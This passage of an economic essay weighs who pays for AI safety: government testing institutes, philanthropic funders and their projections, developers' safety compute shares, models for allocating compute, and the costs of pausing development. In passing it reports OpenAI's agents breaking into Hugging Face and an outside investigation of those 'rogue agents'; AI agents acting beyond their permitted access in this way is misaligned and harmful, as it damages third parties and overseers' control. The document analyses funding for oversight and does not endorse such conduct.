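The British institute is close to its government too, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. So far it has been more stable. Its budget is planned until 2030, so it can offer people jobs and start research that will take several years. A company might cancel such research in a bad quarter, and the American centre, whose funding expires on 11 December, can hardly promise it. But DSIT made the British plan in October 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and the other break-ins of 2026, and a budget set years ahead can be slow to grow when the danger increases.

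Pay is another weakness. According to the Mint column, many of the British institute's technical staff took a pay cut to join. The institute still has more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that some good researchers will accept less money for work they think matters, especially if it gives them access to unreleased models. But it may not be able to hire 1,000 people on the same terms, because those most willing to take a pay cut probably joined first, and later recruits would cost more. Governments could pay market salaries for a few hundred specialists without much effect on their budgets, but they would have to explain why a tester earns several times as much as a minister.

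On balance, the case for general taxation is good for testing and for research that nobody can sell, but poor for work that mainly improves a company's own product. The American experience suggests attaching conditions to the money, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results unless they would help an attacker.

### Why countries leave the cost to each other

Governments face the same public-good problem as companies. The British institute gives away its testing software and briefs allied governments. If its work makes an American model safer, the model is safer in Brazil and Japan too, whether or not those countries paid.

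Whether a country would gain by paying for risk reduction alone depends partly on its population. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $100 million programme would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 million. Among 340 million Americans, it would avert 34 expected deaths. At $10 million per death averted, that is worth $340 million to the United States, which would gain even if it paid for the whole programme. For Britain, with about 69 million people, the benefit would be worth only $69 million, so it would lose by paying alone. Norway's benefit would be worth less than $6 million.

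Britain and Norway would then do best to wait for the Americans, who have good reason to go ahead without them. But the European Union, with 450 million people, would gain $450 million, so it too could sensibly pay alone. The United States and the EU would each prefer the other to pay, and both might wait too long.

Even when it makes sense for a large country to pay for research alone, it will probably fund less than the world needs. A second $100 million programme that lowered the risk by a further 1 in 50 million would be worth only $68 million to the United States, which would turn it down. Across the world's 8.2 billion people, it would avert 164 expected deaths, worth $1.6 billion at the American value. That value is too high for poorer countries, but even a much lower one would justify the programme.

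Britain spends eight times as much as the United States, and about 40 times as much per person, although by this reasoning it should spend less. One explanation is that Britain gets benefits it doesn't have to share. Its officials see new models before release and learn about threats to British security, and the institute gives a middle-sized country some influence over an industry based mostly in California. National advantage is also part of the case for the American request for 2027, whose aims include promoting American dominance in AI and analysing Chinese models. Congress may be more willing to fund those aims than the safety of mankind.

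Disagreement about the risk may explain more than free-riding does. The Mint column reports that Trump called fears about AI a hoax. A government that believes this sees little danger, so it isn't relying on Britain to deal with it. An agreement to share the costs would help with free-riding, but it wouldn't persuade such a government to join.

Size also helps less when the safety measure is a slowdown. Research is useful even if only one country pays for it, because others can use the results. If America slowed its developers while China's carried on, it would bear the whole cost and might be little safer. Trump objects to a slowdown because China could gain ground. That objection doesn't apply to paying more testers, which would slow American companies very little. Even at Obernolte's $100 million, it would cost less than one day of Anthropic's revenue.

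## What philanthropists pay

Private donors will probably give about $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026, around 20 times the combined budgets of the British and American institutes. The $1.9 billion is the sum of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform that also makes grants. The same funders gave about $570 million in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017.

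### Who gives what

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | A guess from its announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its upper limit for all causes |
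| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Grants recommended so far |
| Lightcone Commons | Nothing | $45 million | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess |
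| Four smaller funders | About $7 million | $33 million | Mostly part-year totals scaled up |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Longview advises rich donors and directs most of its money by recommending grants for them to make. SFF began with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Astralis pools contributions from more than a dozen donors for work mainly in Europe and Asia.

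Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. An earlier edition's forecast of $350 million from Longview came from doubling the increase in a total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare, so its safety grants will almost certainly be less than $100 million.

The bulletin also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and both are on the list of funders. Manifund thinks this hardly affects the total, which is reasonable because the four smallest funders, including BlueDot, together account for less than 2% of it.

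### Checking the two largest funders

Coefficient's own figures are similar but cover different things. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. These figures cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and starting organisations. Manifund got its $409 million for 2025 by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. The public lists omit some large grants. In October they showed only $287 million for 2026, so outsiders could check less than a third of the expected billion.

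TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. The other half is slightly too little to cover both the more than $1 billion for AI and the $150 million that Coefficient had already given to biosecurity. The totals may be rounded, or one may count money paid while the other counts money promised.

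Payments and promises differ greatly because Coefficient commits money years ahead. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together the grants come to more than $138 million, but the two organisations would spend only about $58 million of that in a year. The $1.9 billion for 2026 is therefore not a reliable measure of what donors will pay each year.

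The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Its main grants that year were $40.5 million for 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In March 2026 it pledged to give $1 billion within a year, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*.

Only part of the $1 billion is for safety. By June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme. He lists four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Work on the first three could lower catastrophic risk, but the fourth has little to do with it. By 1 November the foundation still hadn't published a list of these grants, so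 outsiders can't tell how much of Manifund's $250 million is safety work.

### Why another estimate is much lower

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) puts funding for "strict" AI safety in 2025 at $0.22 billion, less than 40% of the bulletin's total. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The bulletin generally counts a funder's whole AI safety programme, and for Coefficient it adds grants for other catastrophic risks. Even without those grants, Coefficient's $351 million exceeds the strict total for all funders, so the strict count must exclude much of what Coefficient regards as safety, perhaps including training and computer security.

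Either definition is defensible, but mixing them distorts the growth rate. Comparing the strict figure for 2025 with the bulletin's figure for 2026 would make funding appear to have grown more than eightfold in a year, when it roughly tripled on the bulletin's own figures.

### Where the $370 billion comes from

Much larger sums could follow, because the people and institutions that own OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give away a lot of their wealth. Ransohoff (2026) calculated the best-known estimate, $370 billion, by adding up three pools of money in her May essay, *The third wave of American philanthropy*.

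The largest sum is the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion when the company was valued at $850 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff valued this pledge at about $90 billion, assuming that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion. Another source had estimated that Anthropic's employees had $20–40 billion in donor-advised funds when the company was worth $350 billion. Ransohoff raised that estimate to $60 billion. A donor-advised fund is an account that gives donors tax relief immediately and lets them choose the charities later.

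As TNW points out, Berger's widely reported forecast of $40 billion a year in new giving is essentially Ransohoff's calculation restated, so it doesn't independently confirm her estimate. Ransohoff assumed that donors would give away 10% of the $370 billion each year, or $37 billion. If the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave 15%, she thinks the figure would be nearer $100 billion. Her starting numbers are also uncertain, since she puts the founders' combined stake at 12–18%, and at 18% their pledge would be worth $130 billion.

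The 10% annual giving rate is harder to defend than the valuations. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion published by the magazine Asterisk, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that earlier waves of rich philanthropists gave about 1–1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the $370 billion would produce less than $6 billion a year for all causes. Berger had already said that these donors may spend faster than earlier ones, and he replied that donor-advised funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich roughly accepted that average but said that the industry doesn't publish accounts for each fund, so some donors may leave their money untouched for decades. He also said that 10% could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to give now.

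### From wealth to safety grants

PierreChuzeville's model tries to work out how much of this money would reach strict AI safety.

The model starts with gross wealth of $310.7 billion: $221.5 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders and $10.9 billion from Anthropic's employees. Nearly all the difference from Ransohoff's total is in the employees' wealth, for which her figure is more than five times as high. The model then estimates how much of the wealth its owners can turn into cash, since shares in a private company are hard to sell. It also estimates what fraction of that cash they will pay out each year, and what fraction of those payments will go to safety.

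In the base case, annual funding for strict safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays about level until 2035. The jump comes in a single year because, in the model, both the foundation and the founders can sell large amounts of stock in 2028. The employees' wealth counts towards the gross total but adds nothing to the $6.84 billion.

Anthropic's founders supply $3.68 billion of that sum and the OpenAI Foundation $3.17 billion, although the foundation is nearly three times as rich. Each year the founders contribute 4.7% of their pool and the foundation 1.4%. If both could sell everything and gave away 10% a year, the founders would devote almost half of their donations to strict safety and the foundation about a seventh. These shares illustrate the result and are not inputs to the model, but they show how much the result depends on guesses about what a few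 people will want to fund.

The foundation's part looks optimistic given its announced plans. It expects to invest $25 billion "in the years ahead" in AI resilience and life sciences combined. Spending $3.17 billion a year on strict safety alone would use up the $25 billion in eight years and leave nothing for curing diseases. The foundation could announce more, since $25 billion is only about a ninth of its estimated wealth.

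The result also depends on ownership stakes. If Anthropic's founders held one percentage point more of the company, the model's estimate would rise by $326 million a year, about one and a half times the strict total for 2025. The founders provide 61% of the money in the pessimistic case, and the foundation provides 57% in the optimistic case. PierreChuzeville calls it "a scenario model, not a forecast" and says it depends on private valuations, the timing of sales, donors' behaviour and the field's ability to spend.

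The model's timing is already doubtful. Anthropic went public in November 2026, four months after the model appeared, so its founders may be able to sell shares before 2028 if the usual restrictions on insiders allow it. The figure for 2027 also looks low, because strict safety would receive about $0.7 billion in 2026 if it kept its 2025 share of the bulletin's total. Funding could still grow enormously by 2028, but from a higher starting point and perhaps over more than one year.

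### How much the field could use

A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can spend usefully in a year, given its people and organisations. PierreChuzeville estimates that strict AI safety could use $0.92 billion in 2028, only 13% of the money available. Unspent money would reach about $20 billion by the end of 2032. Capacity would catch up with funding in 2033 and reach $14.86 billion a year by 2035, more than twice what donors would be giving.

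To catch up by 2033, the field would have to increase its useful spending by almost 50% a year for five years, nearly twice the recent growth rate of its technical workforce. Spending more on computing could make up some of the difference. A budget of $6.84 billion would pay for nearly 14,000 researchers at $500,000 each, or about 3,400 at $2 million each, including heavy computing. A few thousand researchers with very large computing budgets could therefore spend the money, but it is less clear whether they would spend it well.

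Grantmakers are scarce too. Manifund could find only three publicly named staff in the OpenAI Foundation's resilience team, or more than $80 million of expected grants each. Coefficient Giving has about 75 people for its $1 billion, or about $13 million each. It says that lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

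Coefficient has responded by making larger grants with fewer approvals. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also encourages recipients to buy more computing power and to raise salaries to compete for talent. Higher salaries make it easier to spend money, but they produce more research only if they attract people who would otherwise have done something else.

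Some small projects still lack money, even though the field is also short of senior people. In 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and it funded 33 projects at an average of about $30,000. Even if the reviewers were too generous, some decent projects still can't get funding, and a few million dollars would pay for them.

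Coefficient argues that donors should give early because organisations need time to hire and expand, so a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years. If PierreChuzeville is even roughly right, this is sensible advice. Money spent in 2026 on training supervisors and starting research groups would raise how much the field could use in 2028, when money may be much easier to find.

### What donors can do that governments can't

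Donors were funding AI safety years before Britain or the United States had a testing institute. They can also decide quickly, whereas America's testing centre has to wait for Congress to settle its budget. Twelve days after first discussing the idea with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows why early money can be useful. OpenAI brought in Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, another outside organisation, who spent six days on its premises studying what its agents had done. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November, before anyone knew that such an investigation would be needed. Berger told Semafor, in an interview that TNW quotes, that government wouldn't move as fast, and said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily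 want them regulating themselves". But the grant gave Redwood no right to enter OpenAI. Redwood got access because OpenAI invited it, and a less willing company could have refused.

Philanthropy can also pay for work that companies and governments dislike. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. A developer has little reason to fund a campaign to restrict its own business, and a government that considers fears about AI a hoax won't fund one either. Astralis supports cooperation with China, which it would be hard to persuade Congress to fund.

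### A few people choose the priorities

Coefficient provided 72% of the bulletin's total for 2025 and may provide 54% in 2026. The 2026 figure overstates the field's diversity, because Moskovitz also paid for nearly half of SFF's main round and contributed to Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors gave more than $200 million through Coefficient across all its causes that year. Still, if Coefficient's staff misjudge which research is promising, few other funders are large enough to correct the mistake. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, which speeds up grantmaking but also concentrates power.

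Reich objects that large-scale philanthropy uses private wealth to influence public life, so the public should scrutinise it as it would any other power. Berger sees such philanthropy as an extension of ordinary giving. A person who gives $100 to charity doesn't have to justify the choice to the electorate, and Berger thinks Reich's standard would leave too little room for individual freedom. He also argues that democracies neglect people who can't vote in them. His example is a malaria vaccine, whose main beneficiaries can't vote in American elections. The argument also applies to AI safety, because most of the people an AI catastrophe made in America would kill live outside the United States.

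Reich makes the good point in reply that donors receive tax subsidies. Berger himself says that the subsidy can approach 2:1 for a donor in the top tax bracket, while people who don't itemise their deductions get nothing. Other taxpayers therefore pay part of a rich donor's gift without any say in where it goes. Reich still sees a role for philanthropists, who he thinks should pay for long-term experiments and then ask legislatures to adopt the ones that work. AI testing suits this approach, since a charity could develop a test and a government institute could later require it.

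### When the money comes from AI companies

If the next wave of donations comes from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, a fall in those shares would cut the budget for checking the companies' work. TNW argues that this would happen just as the need for checks grew, but that depends on why the shares fell. If customers lost interest in AI, companies might slow down and the danger might shrink. If a serious accident frightened investors, safety work would lose money when it needed it most. Ransohoff mentions the precedent of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund closed when the company went bankrupt in 2022. Donors could reduce the problem by selling shares early and paying for several years of work in advance.

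Donors who own AI shares may also be less willing to scrutinise the companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI stock, so funding someone who finds a dangerous flaw in OpenAI's models could reduce that wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asking whether the foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. The foundation says it will support independent testing and stronger industry standards. Until it publishes its grants, critics can't check whether the money reaches people who are free to embarrass the company.

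Other funders have tried to stay independent of AI companies. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". When Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. This rule protects better against conflicts of interest, but if every funder adopted it, the field would have to turn away most of the wealth in PierreChuzeville's model.

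Refusing the money would also leave more of it with the people who profit from the risk. A founder who gives away shares gives up wealth, which fits the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. But the founder decides how much to give, when and to whom, and can stop at any time.

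## What AI developers pay

AI developers also pay for safety work inside their own companies, and they choose how much to spend. No frontier developer appears to publish a safety budget in dollars. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took up about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research in one week of July 2026.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company calls the figure conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability research, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. It released the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development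 inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. It plans to let outside evaluators check such numbers.

Press reports also mention 12%, but they disagree about what it measures. Soni describes it as the safety share of research carried out by AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also treats it as a safety share, giving a range of 6–12% depending on the type of research. EconoTimes says that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing, which would not be a measure of safety research. Because of this disagreement, the 6% figure is safer to use.

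By a rough calculation, Anthropic's safety work may have used about $390 million of computing in the first half of 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in that period, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of computing costs, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which draws on the same filing. That leaves about $6.5 billion for research, model development, internal use and free users. The $390 million estimate assumes that all of this was research and that July's 6% safety share held for the whole six months. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the computing served free users, but even half as much would be nearly five times what the British institute spends in six months.

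Anthropic's safety work looks small when measured by staff. The 2025 headcount listed 40 safety researchers there, and thezvi puts its total staff at about 5,300 in September 2026, so the listed researchers would be less than 1% of the company. But $390 million in six months would give each of the 40 almost $20 million of computing a year. Either many more people do safety work or AI agents use much of the computing, and probably both are true.

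### Why outside estimates differ

Outsiders have even less information about other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the computing that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers, but doesn't separate out safety research.

Another method is to count what the companies publish. In a discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one commenter objected that developers rarely share work that would improve the best models, so published papers make safety look like a larger part of their research than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of other science, which makes its safety share look small beside that of a company that publishes less. Someone else had expected successful capability research to be published after about six months. The commenter replied that it mostly isn't, and that nobody can work out safety's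 share of the research without private data.

An estimate therefore depends on whether its author counts people, papers or computing, and on whether they class a project to stop a model from inventing facts as safety research or ordinary product development.

### The size of the industry

Even Anthropic's $390 million of safety computing over six months was only 2.4% of its revenue for the same period. The available figures for the two best-documented companies vary in quality.

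| Company and period | Revenue | Costs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion in total | Audited, but leaked and not filed |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion for computing | Press report on the draft prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion for computing | Prospectus; half-year figures are usually unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Not given | Press report; treat as unaudited |

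The OpenAI figures come from capefearadvisors. Its paper *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Google and Meta earn most of their money from businesses other than AI, so their total revenue would be a poor measure of the AI industry.

Capital spending is much larger than revenue. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. The forecast doesn't show actual spending in 2026, and if spending keeps rising, the first year will be below the average. The total also overlaps with the developers' own costs, because they rent many of the data centres that others build. Still, 1% of $1.4 trillion is $14 billion, about seven times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

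### Three proposals for a fixed share

In a 2024 *Science* article, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third of the $6.5 billion would be $2.2 billion in six months, more than five times the estimate above.

The strictness of a rule that a third must go to safety depends on which work counts. A company could get closer to a third by relabelling work it already does. If 10% of its research computing goes on work that helps safety and capability equally, counting that work as safety instead of capability would raise its safety share from 6% to 16%. "Ethical use" is broader than safety, and could cover a team that stops a chatbot from giving rude answers.

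OpenAI made a narrower promise in July 2023, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much of the 20% it delivered.

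Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised share would have shrunk as the company's computing grew, because the pledge applied only to the computing it had in 2023. If a company's computing doubles every six months, as in Gan's illustration, it grows 256-fold in four years, and a fifth of the original stock becomes less than 0.1% of the total. Relabelling was a smaller problem here because the purpose was fairly specific, but nobody outside the company could check whether it had used the computing for that purpose at all.

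The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a stricter rule in August 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the group's example, which reserves at least 70% of a developer's computing for customers and 25% for published safety research, with no more than 5% for capability research. The rule is mainly a way to slow development. Mills reports that the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, doesn't believe AI can be scaled safely and doesn't want the top companies to use their vast computing to improve models.

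With so little computing left for capability research, companies would have a strong reason to report some of it as safety research. If a fifth of the "safety" computing actually went to capability research, that research would have twice its allowance. The requirement to publish helps, because other researchers can judge whether the results concern safety. But they can't easily tell how much computing a paper used, and some safety work, such as a method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model, would be unwise to publish.

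To check the 70% for customers, an inspector would have to know whom the chips were serving as well as what they were doing. Cloud providers can tell whether chips are training a model or running one, but a developer may also run models for its own work. According to Soni, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August.

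The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests a rule that would apply only once the danger became serious. Governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing and staff to serving customers or to research that makes further automation safer. While the risk is low, this avoids arguments over what share of resources companies should devote to safety, but those arguments would return when the stakes were highest.

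All of these rules would work better if they bound every developer. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model in which each additional competitor leads companies to shift resources from safety to speed. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for monitoring and auditors but, as Gan points out, doesn't specify how much computing should go to safety.

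### One stock of computing, three uses

Even with a fixed safety share, a developer must decide where the extra computing should come from. In a paper on allocation, Gan tries to answer this for a single developer over the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The developer gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total computing doubles every six months.

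The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the computing it gets, so halving its share of a developer's computing slows it to about 71% of its original pace. Because the developer's total computing keeps growing, the research finishes only 4.1 months late.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning needs no extra computing, because a developer learns by watching the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Nearly tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

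Some of the danger comes from each month that a powerful model exists, and some from each step to a stronger one. Slower development increases the first kind and leaves the second unchanged, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. The total danger over the period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

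A regulator then chooses the split that makes H as small as possible, subject to two limits. Customers must not lose more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the developer.

### Whether customers or research should give up computing

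If developers take computing from customers, the customers lose services immediately, but every new model still arrives on time. If developers take it from capability research instead, customers keep the same computing for now but wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for extra computing, because capability research can stop and release its half once the final system exists, so delaying that system delays the release.

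Whether it is better to take computing from research or from customers depends mostly on whether customers could use the released computing. At the split Gan uses for the comparison, a unit taken from research reduces the hazard by 25% more than one taken from customers, because it also gains time. But if customers could use everything released at the end, the delay would deprive them of so many services that taking computing from research would reduce the hazard by only 0.062 per unit of lost services, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers. If they could use none of it, the figure for research would be 0.111, making research the better source. The two are equal when customers would end up with 63.5% of all computing.

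With a fixed split of computing, customers can afford to raise the safety share to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Shifting more of the safety research to the early stages lowers it to 51%. Safety research then starts with more than a third of the computing and falls back to 5% once development is halfway to its endpoint. Using early computing for safety sacrifices little because there is less of it and the models are less useful to customers, and the knowledge gained protects all later development.

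If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The two results are more similar than they look, because the cumulative hazard falls by almost half in both cases.

Allowing the regulator to cut research as well makes little difference at this budget, but much more if customers can give up more.

| Services customers may lose | Customers pay for everything | Research may pay too, all released computing usable | Research may pay too, none usable |
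|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

The percentages in the last three columns are the remaining chance of catastrophe, which starts at 75%. Customers become a worse source as they give up more, because each further cut removes services they value more.

### How far to trust the model

The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the judgement that a much safer approach would lower the probability to 40%. Gan interprets that approach as a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. If safety research is less productive than that, the benefit would be smaller. The 50%, 5% and 45% are also assumptions, although the 5% is close to Anthropic's estimate.

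The most generous assumption is that the danger ends when the final system arrives, perhaps because a system still under control can help to align its successors. If the danger continued at full strength, a fixed split at the 11.5% budget would leave a 99% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see exactly how the developer uses its computing, so the model leaves out relabelling. Anthropic says in its filing that it assesses computing as a whole, not by individual task, so the accounts such a regulator would need don't exist yet.

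Whether it costs less to take computing from capability research or from customers also depends on how much research has to begin with. Taking it from research costs less if research starts with more than 64% of the total, however much customers could use later, while taking it from customers costs less if research starts with less than 42%. OpenAI devoted about three-quarters of its computing spending to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Gan cites. At Anthropic, at least 73% went to uses other than paying customers in the first half of 2026.

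On those accounts, Gan concludes that extra safety computing at Anthropic should come from capability research. The 73% includes free users, so the true research share could be below the 64% line. But Anthropic's paying customers already want more computing than it can supply, and studies of demand suggest that the cost of taking services from them would rise quickly. Both points favour taking the computing from research. I would not defend the model's exact threshold, but the model does not justify a rule that leaves capability research untouched and rations customers further.

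### What a pause costs

Developers have already accepted some delay. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, postponed releases, and initially limited who could use some new models. It then announced the six-week delay in November.

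The engineers Anthropic moved to safety and security make up about 3% of its staff, if there are 150 of them. According to thezvi, the company earns an average of more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee each year. Losing one engineer from capability research wouldn't cost it that much, but it presumably expects its engineers to bring in more than they cost.

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were about $650 million a week, and most of them would continue during a pause in training, but the chips could still be used. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned at least $6.70 for every dollar it spent on computing to serve paying customers. If it stopped a training run and sold some of that computing to customers who were waiting for it, it might earn more that month than it would have without the pause. It couldn't sell all its training computing this way, because computing built for training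 may serve customers badly and extra supply could push prices down.

Gan infers from this that Anthropic values using its computing power for research more than the sales it could make with it, partly because research keeps it ahead of its rivals. A pause would therefore harm the company mainly by weakening its future position.

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for government regulation and asked the industry to support a slowdown. He argued that slower progress could give safety research and testing another year or two. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia replied that companies would manage the pace themselves, and Trump rejected new rules. The call had slowed Anthropic little by early November, when an independent monitoring group found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic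 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

A serious delay would cost far more. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines a developer that first puts all its computing into safety research and then repeats the development it would have done at full speed. The repeat takes a smaller share of its computing than the original would have, because its total computing has grown in the meantime. A developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for safety.

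One version of this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is less productive than in the main scenario. Customers would lose 13% of the services they would otherwise receive over five years, including everything in the first two. Under the plan that lowers the probability from 75% to 51%, they would lose less than 0.4% over the same period. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose $134 billion in sales over two years without customers, slightly more than all the cash and short-term investments it held in June. No company would choose to do this, and few could survive it without help.

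### Who bears the cost of delay

If a company pauses alone, its shareholders pay first. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, and it can't cancel most of the contracts. That is $45–64 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. The contracts make sense if sales keep growing quickly, but if a delay stopped that growth, suppliers would take most of Anthropic's revenue before it had paid its staff. OpenAI would find a delay harder to absorb, since it had an operating loss of almost $21 billion in 2025 and depends on investors to cover its losses.

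If every developer slowed down together, companies might save money on training runs they do mainly to keep up with one another. More of the burden would then fall on customers, who would wait longer for better models and might pay more for existing ones. Customers' spending is growing quickly, and a group that spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026. Even a few months' delay could therefore matter to businesses that have planned around the next model.

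Many of the people who would wait longest aren't customers. If a better model would have helped to find a cancer drug a year sooner, the delay harms patients who die during that year, but no company's accounts record that harm. Old and seriously ill people lose the most from waiting, and they have fewer years to gain from a safer future than anyone else. A healthy child usually loses little from a year's delay in new medicines compared with the benefit of a lower chance of dying in a catastrophe. Gan's model can't settle this conflict, because it measures lost services and the risk of catastrophe separately and puts no price on either.

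## Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Governments, donors and AI developers decide what to spend on safety without an agreed estimate of how much would be enough. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concludes that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP every year for about a decade, currently more than $310 billion a year. The average in his simulations is 8% of GDP.

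Jones reaches these figures without putting any value on future generations, and he assumes a risk of only 1%. But he had to guess how much safety the money would buy. His published percentages also seem to contain a unit error that makes them much too high.

### The comparison with Covid

During the pandemic, Americans faced about a 0.3% risk of dying, and they cut back their economic activity enough to lose the country nearly 4% of its GDP. Many experts think that AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade or two, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

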